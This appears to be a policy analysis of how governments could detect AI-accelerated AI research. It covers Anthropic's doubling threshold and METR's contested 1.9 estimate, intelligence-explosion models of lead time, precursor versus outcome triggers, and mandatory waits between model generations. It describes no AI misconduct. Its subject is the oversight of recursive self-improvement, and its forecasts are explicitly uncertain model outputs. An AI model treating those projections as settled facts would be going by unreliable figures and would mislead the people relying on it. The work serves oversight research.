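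People had already disagreed in this way about Claude Mythos Preview. In a discussion on the writer Benjamin Todd's blog, one chart showed the model on trend, while Anthropic's own index put it about six months of progress ahead of a model released only 2.2 months earlier. A commenter explained that both charts used the same AECI scores, but one had converted them to Epoch AI's scale to compare them with scores for OpenAI's and Google's models.

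A company's progress can also speed up because it is catching up with its rivals. If Anthropic learned in 2026 to do what OpenAI had done in 2025, Anthropic's trend line would steepen while the best AI in the world improved at the old rate. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy avoided this by measuring the world's most capable model. A government needs a company's own trend line to tell whether that company's research is accelerating, but it should also check the line for the whole industry before concluding that AI in general is improving faster.

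METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, but the threshold concerns overall capabilities. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speedup may not extend to more complicated work.

### An interval wider than the gap

The index estimate of 1.9 was 0.1 below the threshold, and its 95% interval was 1.3 wide. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 40% chance that the true multiple on this index was above two. Anthropic and METR could therefore both be accurate if Anthropic called a crossing unproven and METR called it plausible.

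A threshold of "two" therefore needs a rule for uncertain estimates, as a coding threshold does. The table assumes the interval keeps the same proportions as METR's, with its lower end at 79% of the central estimate and its upper end at 147%.

| When the trigger goes off | Central estimate needed | At METR's 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The upper end of the interval reaches 2 | about 1.4 | Crossed |
| The central estimate reaches 2 | 2 | Not crossed |
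| The lower end of the interval reaches 2 | about 2.5 | Not crossed |

Depending on the choice of rule, the effective threshold can be as low as 1.4 or as high as 2.5, a much larger difference than the one Anthropic and METR were discussing. More data would narrow the interval, but a company releases only a few major models a year, and each adds little. By the time there is enough data, the multiple may have changed.

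METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, a wider range than the statistical error produced. A regulator can't remove that uncertainty by testing more models, but it can stop anyone from choosing the method after seeing the results by publishing the benchmarks, the two periods and the way of fitting the lines before the trigger takes effect.

### The choice of baseline

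The July policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. METR's baseline was all the progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not match. During those months, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models, although it could not determine the exact rate.

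If progress ran at the older pace for the first half of METR's baseline period and 2.5 times as fast for the second half, the average would be 1.75 times the older pace. Doubling that average would give 3.5 times the older pace, which is only 1.4 times the pace of the second half. Anthropic could then accept METR's data and still deny that the pace of progress had doubled, if a period of about ten months counted as "sustained".

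That example may exaggerate the problem. According to Mowshowitz, the August report shows Anthropic's Opus models still following the earlier trend, so the company's own progress may have been fairly steady before Mythos Preview. The measured speedup could also be too low, because AI was already helping with research in 2025. If AI had made the baseline 10% faster, a measured doubling would be a 2.2-fold speedup over research without AI.

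Cotra concluded from the public version of the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. The case would probably have been stronger on the older baseline, because progress from 2018 to 2024 included no reasoning models until the very end. A law should define its baseline by a fixed pair of dates, since people can argue indefinitely about which past rate was the fastest sustained one.

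### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration that began in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic did not believe that AI had caused the jump to Mythos Preview.

That jump matters because it lies within the period METR measured. If Mythos Preview brought six months of progress in 2.2 months, and Anthropic otherwise kept its old pace, a year would contain nearly 16 months of progress, a multiple of about 1.3 without any lasting acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, estimates a larger one, which would raise the multiple to about 1.5. The analysis also suggests that Mythos Preview may have been a larger model that used more computing power than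 the trend predicted. In that case, progress could slow again once computing power returned to its trend.

METR had better evidence on this point because it saw Anthropic's figures for training compute, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The later models are also evidence against a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the public models alone are consistent with one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models continue the faster climb. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An evaluator without access to unreleased models could reasonably have argued that nothing lasting had changed.

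The policy's wording also leaves open whether a doubling "plausibly attributable" to AI means that AI was the main cause or that AI by itself doubled the pace. If progress is twice as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast. That would count as a crossing on the first reading but not on the second, which would require overall progress to reach 2.25 times its old rate if AI's share stayed at 80%.

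Another way to check the estimate is to work out how much faster staff would have to be working. Cotra reasons that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast, because progress also depends on growth in training compute. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, labor would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

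Greenblatt's formula from Redwood Research gives lower numbers, assuming no extra computing power for experiments. An AI contribution of 1.8 implies a labor acceleration of about 4.2. If AI's share was still 80%, the labor acceleration would be about 1.75 if overall progress was 1.3 times as fast, and about 9 if it was three times as fast. Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in the spring was 1.55, and he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

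Either AI's help to researchers grew several times more valuable within about half a year, or METR's central estimate is too high. The first is possible, because Anthropic's internal models improved a great deal over those months. But METR's low figure of 1.3 would fit Greenblatt's spring estimate without such a large increase. The staff's report of a twelvefold gain doesn't settle which explanation is right, because developers in METR's trials have badly misjudged their own speed.

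### Evidence that only METR saw

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The public can therefore examine the index but not the case for the second half of the threshold.

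Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because detailed figures on what makes training more efficient could help rivals speed up, which is the danger the threshold concerns. Anthropic also gave METR the private risk report and let it publish a less favorable conclusion than Anthropic's. But the redactions also protect the company from criticism, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

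Publishing all the evidence would not have ended the disagreement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings when the Associated Press asked. But that same week, Cotra reported that Anthropic had warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is closer to METR's view than August's "not yet" was, but it still places the crossing in the future.

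The company can also point to evidence that AI was not ready to take over its research. The August report describes CoBench, a test in which models try to find the causes of problems Anthropic's staff had already solved. The strongest internal model found 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would find about 85%. Mowshowitz considers the score remarkably high, especially since the test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. But a model can double the pace of research without replacing the researchers, so the result has little bearing on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

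A government could see what Anthropic withheld from the public. The worry about helping rivals doesn't apply to officials who are legally bound to keep the data secret. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Regular inspections would be a better basis for a trigger, because a subpoena comes only after someone becomes suspicious.

The staffing would be modest. METR's work took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it four times a year at five companies would take 560 person-weeks, or roughly a dozen full-time people, though they would need skills that AI companies pay highly for. They would also need the authority to decide whether a company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy leaves that decision to Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August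 report but did not.

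## How much time a milestone leaves before rapid acceleration

METR's judgment that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold came out sixteen weeks after the date it applied to. Whether a government could live with such a delay depends on how long progress takes to become dangerously fast after a crossing. The usable lead time is what the delays leave of that interval:

usable lead time = time from crossing to dangerous pace − time to measure − time to report − time to decide

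Suppose progress becomes dangerously fast ten months after AI crosses a milestone. If evaluators need four months to measure the crossing, the company takes one month to report it, and the government takes three months to decide how to respond, two months remain to carry out its decision. If those first three steps took more than ten months in total, the government would decide only after progress had become dangerously fast.

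Nobody has established what pace is dangerous. A tenfold speedup is a convenient reference point because Chan and colleagues calculate how soon AI might reach it in their September paper on the intelligence explosion.

### A model of progress after full automation

The calculation starts when AI has taken over all of AI research. A stands for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labor. Software then improves at the rate

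dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up with extra labor, and β sets how much harder each improvement makes the next one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

The next step links labor to software. If better software halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many on the same chips, so E doubles when A doubles. If the software instead makes each AI researcher more capable, E rises in proportion to A only if the added capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable, but they make it for simplicity. With E proportional to A, and c a constant,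 the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

In this model, the returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, the same time if r equals 1, and more time if r is below 1.

Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about 16 days. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take about 17 months in total.

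### What is left at each threshold

The same numbers show how much time a later trigger would leave. Because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, all of them together can never take more than 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or 19 months. When progress is m times as fast as at the start, the current doubling time has shrunk to 1/m of its original length, and the time elapsed is

months to reach m = 19 × (1 − 1/m)

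| Speedup that sets off the trigger | Months after full automation | Months left until tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 15.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 0 |

A government that waits for a fivefold speedup instead of a twofold one loses 5.7 of its 7.6 months of warning, or three quarters. The fraction is the same for any r above 1, because a higher r shortens every part of the schedule by the same proportion.

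A measurement delay of sixteen weeks (3.7 months) after a twofold trigger would leave just under four months for reporting, deciding and acting. With the same delay after a fivefold trigger, the measurement would arrive nearly two months after progress had reached tenfold. OpenAI's Critical level has a similar problem because it requires a fivefold pace to last for several months. If "several" means three and the baseline is the pace at full automation, progress would pass tenfold before the company could confirm that it had met the condition.

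Taken literally, the model gives infinitely fast progress after 19 months. Chan and colleagues say this cannot happen because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The formula could still be a fair guide until progress is ten times as fast, when A has risen about 370-fold, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that efficiency can rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before it meets effective limits. On that assumption, software would still have room to improve when progress became ten times as fast.

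### When the clock starts

The table does not apply when AI doubles the pace of progress while people still do part of the research. METR's estimate of about a twofold speedup at Anthropic describes this situation, so it doesn't imply a tenfold pace within eight months. With partial automation, E includes human labor, which does not grow when software improves, so the feedback loop is weaker than in the model. Progress could stay at twice its old speed for years.

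If AI research is already running at twice its old speed when full automation arrives, however, the first doubling takes 2.25 months instead of 4.5, and progress reaches ten times the old speed 7.6 months after full automation instead of 17. A trigger set at twice the old speed and crossed before full automation therefore leaves 7.6 months plus the time it takes to finish automating. The time before full automation might be most of the warning, but the model does not estimate it.

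### How far to trust the estimate of r

The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which argues that the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realize. Their 90% credible intervals for r in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which full automation would not produce a lasting acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain an acceleration by itself.

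Across the central estimates, from 1.2 to 1.9, the lead time still varies by a factor of more than three. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Full automation to tenfold | Twofold to tenfold | Fivefold to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31 months | 14 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 7.6 months | 1.9 months |
| 1.9 | 9 months | 3.9 months | 1 month |

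Estimates of r could be too high because AI companies expanded their computing rapidly during the years the data cover, so some progress attributed to software may have come from more chips. They could be too low because most leave out improvements made after pretraining, and because a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not. Ho and Whitfill measure labor by counting the authors who publish in a field, which could bias their estimate in either direction.

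The λ value of 1.40 is also doubtful, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when crowding and duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) presents the standard version of the equation, in which λ is at most 1. Lowering λ to 1 without changing β would bring r just below 1 and remove the acceleration. If β also falls so that r stays at 1.39, progress takes 23 months to reach tenfold instead of 17, and about ten months to go from twofold to tenfold. Governments shouldn't treat 17 months as a measured figure when planning.

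### Chips for experiments

The model also leaves out computing for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether research labor can make up for scarce computing. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far a company shifts from people to chips when chips become relatively cheaper. If it is above 1, extra labor can replace scarce computing, but if it is below 1, the supply of computing eventually holds progress back, however many AI researchers there are.

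Two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the version that counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labor could easily replace computing. In the version that counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more labor adds nothing without more experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the best models grew so quickly that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

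We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They warn that their second result could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Altho​ff and colleagues (2026) cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024: 90% of its R&D computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by disclosing how large their useful experiments are and whether that size grows with their models.

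Even if chips do become a bottleneck, they may not do so before progress is dangerously fast. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which labor and computing are moderately poor substitutes, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. If labor and computing have equal weight, the ceiling is

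largest possible speedup = 2^(−1/ρ)

where ρ is negative and moves further from zero as labor and computing become worse substitutes. A ρ of −0.2 gives 32, close to the figure above. At −0.3 the ceiling is about ten, at −0.5 it is four, and at −1 it is two. A modest change in a number that nobody has measured well therefore decides whether a fivefold trigger could ever go off.

### Training runs and rounds of research

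In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes 16 days, but training a frontier model can take three months or more. Most of the later gains would have to come from improving existing models or from much shorter training runs. Shorter runs are possible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so AI might keep speeding them up.

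Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time for one trip around the feedback loop, such as from one model to the successor it helps build. A toy example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, shows why it matters. Suppose AIs do the research that keeps doubling chip speeds, and each doubling makes them work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

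Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to make new chips. The first three doublings still take three and a half years, but from the fourth onward each takes three months, so progress settles at eight times its original speed. Ord thinks something like this is likely for AI. Progress would accelerate while automation shortened the generation time, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once that time could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some limit.

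A minimum generation time rules out infinitely fast progress, but it doesn't guarantee a manageable pace. Each generation could bring a larger improvement than the last, and Ord notes that a constant tenfold speedup would already bring many of the dangers of an explosion. The generation time also determines how often a government has a new model to test. If a generation takes three months, the company will have replaced the model before a four-month evaluation ends.

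Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows. If those times fell from three months to one, a regulator would know that its own procedures had become too slow, even before anyone agreed on a progress multiple. He also warns that measuring the strength of the loop over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the relationship may change at higher levels of capability. An r of 1.4 at full automation would therefore be evidence about the following months, but it wouldn't guarantee what happens in them.

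### Research that AI can't take over or divide up

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that a few tasks only people can do would not prevent explosive growth if automation of the other tasks advances fast enough. Their model includes research outside software and a feedback loop in which economic growth funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the model's growth becomes infinite.

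The six-year figure is the time to infinite growth in a model of the wider economy, while the 17-month figure is the time to a tenfold pace in software alone. Because the two measure different things, a government should not treat the longer one as extra time to respond to AI research.

Even fully automated research may be hard to divide among millions of AI systems. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In AI research, many experiments likewise depend on the results of earlier ones, and a million researchers need some way to avoid repeating each other's work.

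Standard models assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. In Trammell's model, the ability to coordinate researchers limits how many are useful at any moment. If that ability improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, progress explodes as in the standard models. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

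Nobody knows which case applies to AI. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing when extra agents stop helping. The test would be cheap compared with a training run. OpenAI's chips might support 20 million AI researchers, and the test would show whether they could do anything close to the work of 20 million researchers.

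### A loop that runs before full automation

Because Chan and colleagues' model starts at full automation, it can't say whether today's partial automation has already set off an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues address that question. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than one:

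return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

The first number is the ratio of how fast algorithms have improved to how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. The third number is about 6.5 when they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, meaning that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. For the three numbers to multiply to at least 1, the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each point.

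At 15% per point, every doubling of efficiency also doubles research productivity, which is barely enough to keep the loop going. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive, and the loop's strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6. On these figures, the acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding staff and chips, and a twofold speedup would not by itself lead to a tenfold one.

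That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year, and use threefold in their calculation. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the required gain would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return and raise the required gain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

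They also expect temporary spurts in AI progress, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If two necessary processes each take half of the computing, and AI nearly eliminates the computing one of them needs, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. A government that saw progress double during such a spurt might have years before the next increase, or might never see one. It could distinguish a spurt from the start of a longer acceleration by asking the company which parts of training AI had improved and how much further each could improve.

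### Intervals between milestones in forecasts

Forecasters estimate lead times more directly by estimating when each milestone will arrive. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, AI that can do all of AI research about half a year later, and superintelligence around the end of that year. A government that used the superhuman coder as its trigger would have roughly six months before AI could do the research without people.

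The interval depends on an estimate of how long people without AI would need to get from the first milestone to the second. On one reading of the forecast, they would need about five years. AI shortens this according to how much it speeds up progress along the way:

| Average speedup between the milestones | Time to cover five years of research |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 months |
| 5 | 12 months |
| 10 | 6 months |

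The scenario's half year thus implies that progress is about ten times as fast on average between the two milestones. If coding is only half the work of AI research, a superhuman coder alone can't produce that speedup, so other research skills would have to improve quickly too. At METR's estimate of about a twofold speedup, a coding trigger would leave two and a half years, or less if the pace kept rising.

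The later AI Futures Model, from the same group, accounts more fully for those other skills. It includes research taste, the ability to choose experiments that pay off, so the interval after the coder milestone depends on how fast AI's taste improves as well as on how much code it writes. In their 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues still expect AI that can take over all of AI research in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That is at most 13 months from early December 2026. If the coder milestone is still ahead, the interval after it must be shorter than that on this forecast, closer to the original scenario's six months than to the 30 months in the table.

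### Creating lead time by rule

A government could also lengthen the interval by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. *AI 2040: Plan A*, also from the AI Futures Project, includes a similar rule, which Bodkin and colleagues describe as a mandatory lag before a company may use a model for AI R&D, combined with caps on computing for capabilities research.

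In Ord's terms, both rules set a minimum generation time. Whether that limits the pace depends on how large an improvement each new model may bring. Suppose A would normally double every 4.5 months, and a company completes one step in each waiting period. The fastest progress the rule allows is then

largest speedup = doublings per step × 4.5 months / length of the wait

| Improvement in each step | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
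|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 7.5 | 5 |
| 100-fold | 15 | 10 |

A wait after every doubling would keep progress close to its starting pace, while a wait only after every hundredfold improvement would still allow ten times that pace if the company could make such large steps without the new model's help. It might be able to, because older AI systems could keep working during the wait. The caps in *AI 2040: Plan A* would help by limiting how much research those systems could do. A regulator could instead limit the size of each step.

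The definition of "much stronger" also matters for small steps, because a company could release a series of internal models, each slightly better than the last, and never have to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor, would prevent this.

The wait also has to be long enough to complete a study and act on the results. METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days. A 60-day wait would end before a study of that length was finished, and a 90-day wait would leave 12 days to read the results and decide whether to let the model start work on its successor. A regulator could save time by placing evaluators inside the company before the model is finished, so that only the tests of the model itself have to happen during the wait. The regulator would also need the power to extend the wait if the results were unclear.

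## Early signs or observed effects

A government can also gain time by watching for an earlier event. Possible triggers measure different stages of one causal chain, in which AI becomes able to do research work, companies use it, their researchers get more done, AI capabilities improve faster, and the effects reach the rest of the world.

| Stage | What a trigger could measure |
|---|---|
| Capability | Coding tests, time horizons, tests of whole projects |
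| Use inside labs | Agent-workdays, AI's share of the code or of the R&D work |
| Faster research labor | Labor acceleration, staff surveys |
| Faster progress | The progress multiple, the slope of a capability index |
| Effects outside | Discoveries, company revenue, security flaws found |

Precursors come from the first three stages and outcome indicators from the last two. An earlier signal gives more warning but is less reliable, because more stages must follow before progress speeds up. Suppose each stage leads to the next 80% of the time, after three months. A capability test would then give nine months' warning, but progress would speed up only about half the time (0.8³, or 51%). A count of AI labor would give six months' warning, with progress speeding up 64% of the time, and a measure of labor acceleration would give three months' warning, with progress speeding up 80% of the time.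 Measuring progress directly would produce no false alarms but would give no advance warning.

Real events don't follow the chain neatly. Hiring, more chips or a new training method can speed up progress without any help from AI. Capable models can also have effects outside AI research without making that research any faster. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project.

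### When each candidate would have gone off

Companies and evaluators have published enough information to establish, at least roughly, when many of the candidate milestones were reached. Some of the thresholds below, such as AI writing half of the code, are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Event | Stage | When it happened | When the public could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models start improving about twice as fast | Progress | Around October 2025 | November 5, 2026, with lower estimates from September |
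| Anthropic's heaviest AI users report doubled output | Labor | By November 2025 | November 2025 |
| AI reruns published research almost perfectly | Capability | By March 2026 | Soon afterward |
| The best time horizon passes a working day | Capability | By March 2026 | By March 2026 |
| AI writes half of Anthropic's merged code | Use | Between February 2025 and May 2026 | By June 2026 |
| OpenAI's agents run for longer than its researchers work | Use | June 2026 or soon after | September 6, 2026 |
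| AI leads a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work | Use | Between March and August 2026 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | Capability | By September 2026 | September 6, 2026 |
| AI is probably the main cause of Anthropic's speedup | Progress | By October 2026 | November 5, 2026 |

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown that AI met the full definition of a superhuman coder, could train its own successor, or had made progress five times as fast.

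### Effects that began early and came to light late

Progress at Anthropic began to speed up before most of the precursors in the table occurred, but METR's estimate of the speedup appeared after all of them. A government relying on public information would have learned of the precursors in roughly the order they happened, but would have received the clearest evidence of the speedup last.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the speedup began in October 2025. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason. The first row of the table therefore gives the date of a speedup from any cause, and the last row gives the date of one driven mainly by AI.

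Some of the delay was unavoidable. In a July research note, METR (2026) calls an acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", because nobody can observe it until a model has the new capabilities. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, the pace doubles, and each model's score is uncertain by three points either way. After three and a half months, the newest model would be only about three points above the old trend, which could be measurement error. Evaluators would need at least one more model to distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. Half a year is a reasonable guess for the shortest possible delay, but the public waited about a year.

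The rest of the delay came from analysis and publication. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.5 or more in a system card from late September and about 1.7 in another, before METR estimated 1.9. A close reader of these documents could have suspected a large acceleration about six weeks before METR published its assessment.

Publication delays can cancel the advantage of tracking an earlier stage. OpenAI published its count of agent labor up to three months after agents overtook staff. If agent labor rises three months before progress speeds up, but the count is published three months late, a government learns no sooner than it would from an immediate measure of progress. A legislature can shorten the reporting delay by requiring companies to report monthly instead of quarterly, though it can't change how long greater use of AI takes to speed up progress.

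A regulator could also require companies to report the date each model becomes available to most of their employees. According to Brinsa, METR found these dates useful for Anthropic's models because they put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Brinsa argues that once a model helps build its successor, any oversight has to happen between the internal advance and its disclosure. With the date, a regulator would know when that period begins, and the company would not have to reveal how it trained the model.

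### Precursors that predicted badly

Benchmarks have been poor warnings of an imminent speedup. By March 2026, AI systems scored close to the maximum on tests of rerunning published research, but AI led only 1% of Anthropic's R&D work that month. Models also came close to the maximum score on SWE-bench, although project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed its tests.

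Anthropic's own tests neared their limits even earlier. In November 2025 wunan, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, quoted a thread whose writer pointed out that all of the company's tests of AI R&D ability were close to saturation, the point at which models score near the maximum. The company's heaviest AI users also reported a median doubling of their output, though the thread's writer suspected that these reports were inflated. A trigger based on the tests would have gone off when AI was probably not yet the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress.

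Whether that would have been a failure depends on how long the trigger allows for the acceleration to follow. Within a year of those reports, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main cause. A prediction of an AI-driven speedup within six months would probably have been wrong, but a twelve-month prediction looks about right. A law that uses a precursor should state this period in advance. Otherwise, supporters can defend any early alarm by saying the acceleration is still coming.

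Saturation is also a problem for outcome indicators, because they often use the same benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR listed the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among its concerns.

A precursor milestone that is set too high can trigger a warning too late. The forum post that criticized OpenAI's fivefold line proposed halting development when METR's time horizon reached two months. In November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach two months of work about eleven months later. The limit was proposed for stopping development, but if it were used to warn of faster progress, the warning would come nearly two years after Anthropic's trend line steepened.

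### The arguments for using only one kind

The argument for relying on precursors alone is that a government may not have time to wait for confirmation. Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If that is right, waiting another year for an estimate like METR's would use up the remaining time. With precursors, no one has to work out why progress sped up, which METR could do only tentatively after eleven weeks inside the company. Evaluators can also test what a model can do before its developer puts it to work. Bodkin and colleagues call even the broad set of metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues "lagging proxies" for automation.

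Supporters of outcome indicators can reply that nobody knows which capabilities lead to an acceleration, so any single test of ability might measure the wrong one. As METR points out in its July note, reports of AI's contributions to research are also biased toward successes, which makes them hard to generalize from.

I find the first argument stronger for starting to pay attention and the second stronger for issuing a warning. But outcomes can give false signals too. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in capabilities, it had to compare many possible trends, including a straight line, a line with a sudden bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. A single bend could come from people inventing a new kind of model, without AI doing any more of the research.

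Effects further from the labs are even harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The rise therefore need not mean that either company's growth accelerated.

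The combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even when each company grows at a constant rate. For example, if one company earns $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns $100 million and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue rises 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

Discoveries may be a better outside measure because researchers often publish them with a date. METR's *Notes* include an August 2026 analysis of whether language models have sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, though a surge in mathematical discoveries might only mean that AI had become good at mathematics. The *Notes* also include an April analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The speedrun is closer to AI research, and METR sorted its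 advances by whether people or agents contributed them. Companies can't delay the release of such public records, although their most valuable discoveries may never appear in them.

### A rule with two steps

A government can use precursors to decide when to measure more closely, and outcome indicators to decide when to warn. For instance, closer measurement could begin when AI completes half of a set of month-long coding tasks, or when the amount of AI labor in a company's research triples within a quarter. Evaluators would then enter the company, receive monthly data on all its models, and set the benchmarks and the baseline. The government would issue the warning if the evaluators estimated that progress had reached, say, 1.5 times its old rate.

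A mistaken first step would use some staff time. If the acceleration were real, the step would save time because the evaluators would already have the data and an agreed method. Starting early also matters for measuring the baseline, because developers become less willing to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) called the data from its repeated trial "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown. This was partly because METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part.

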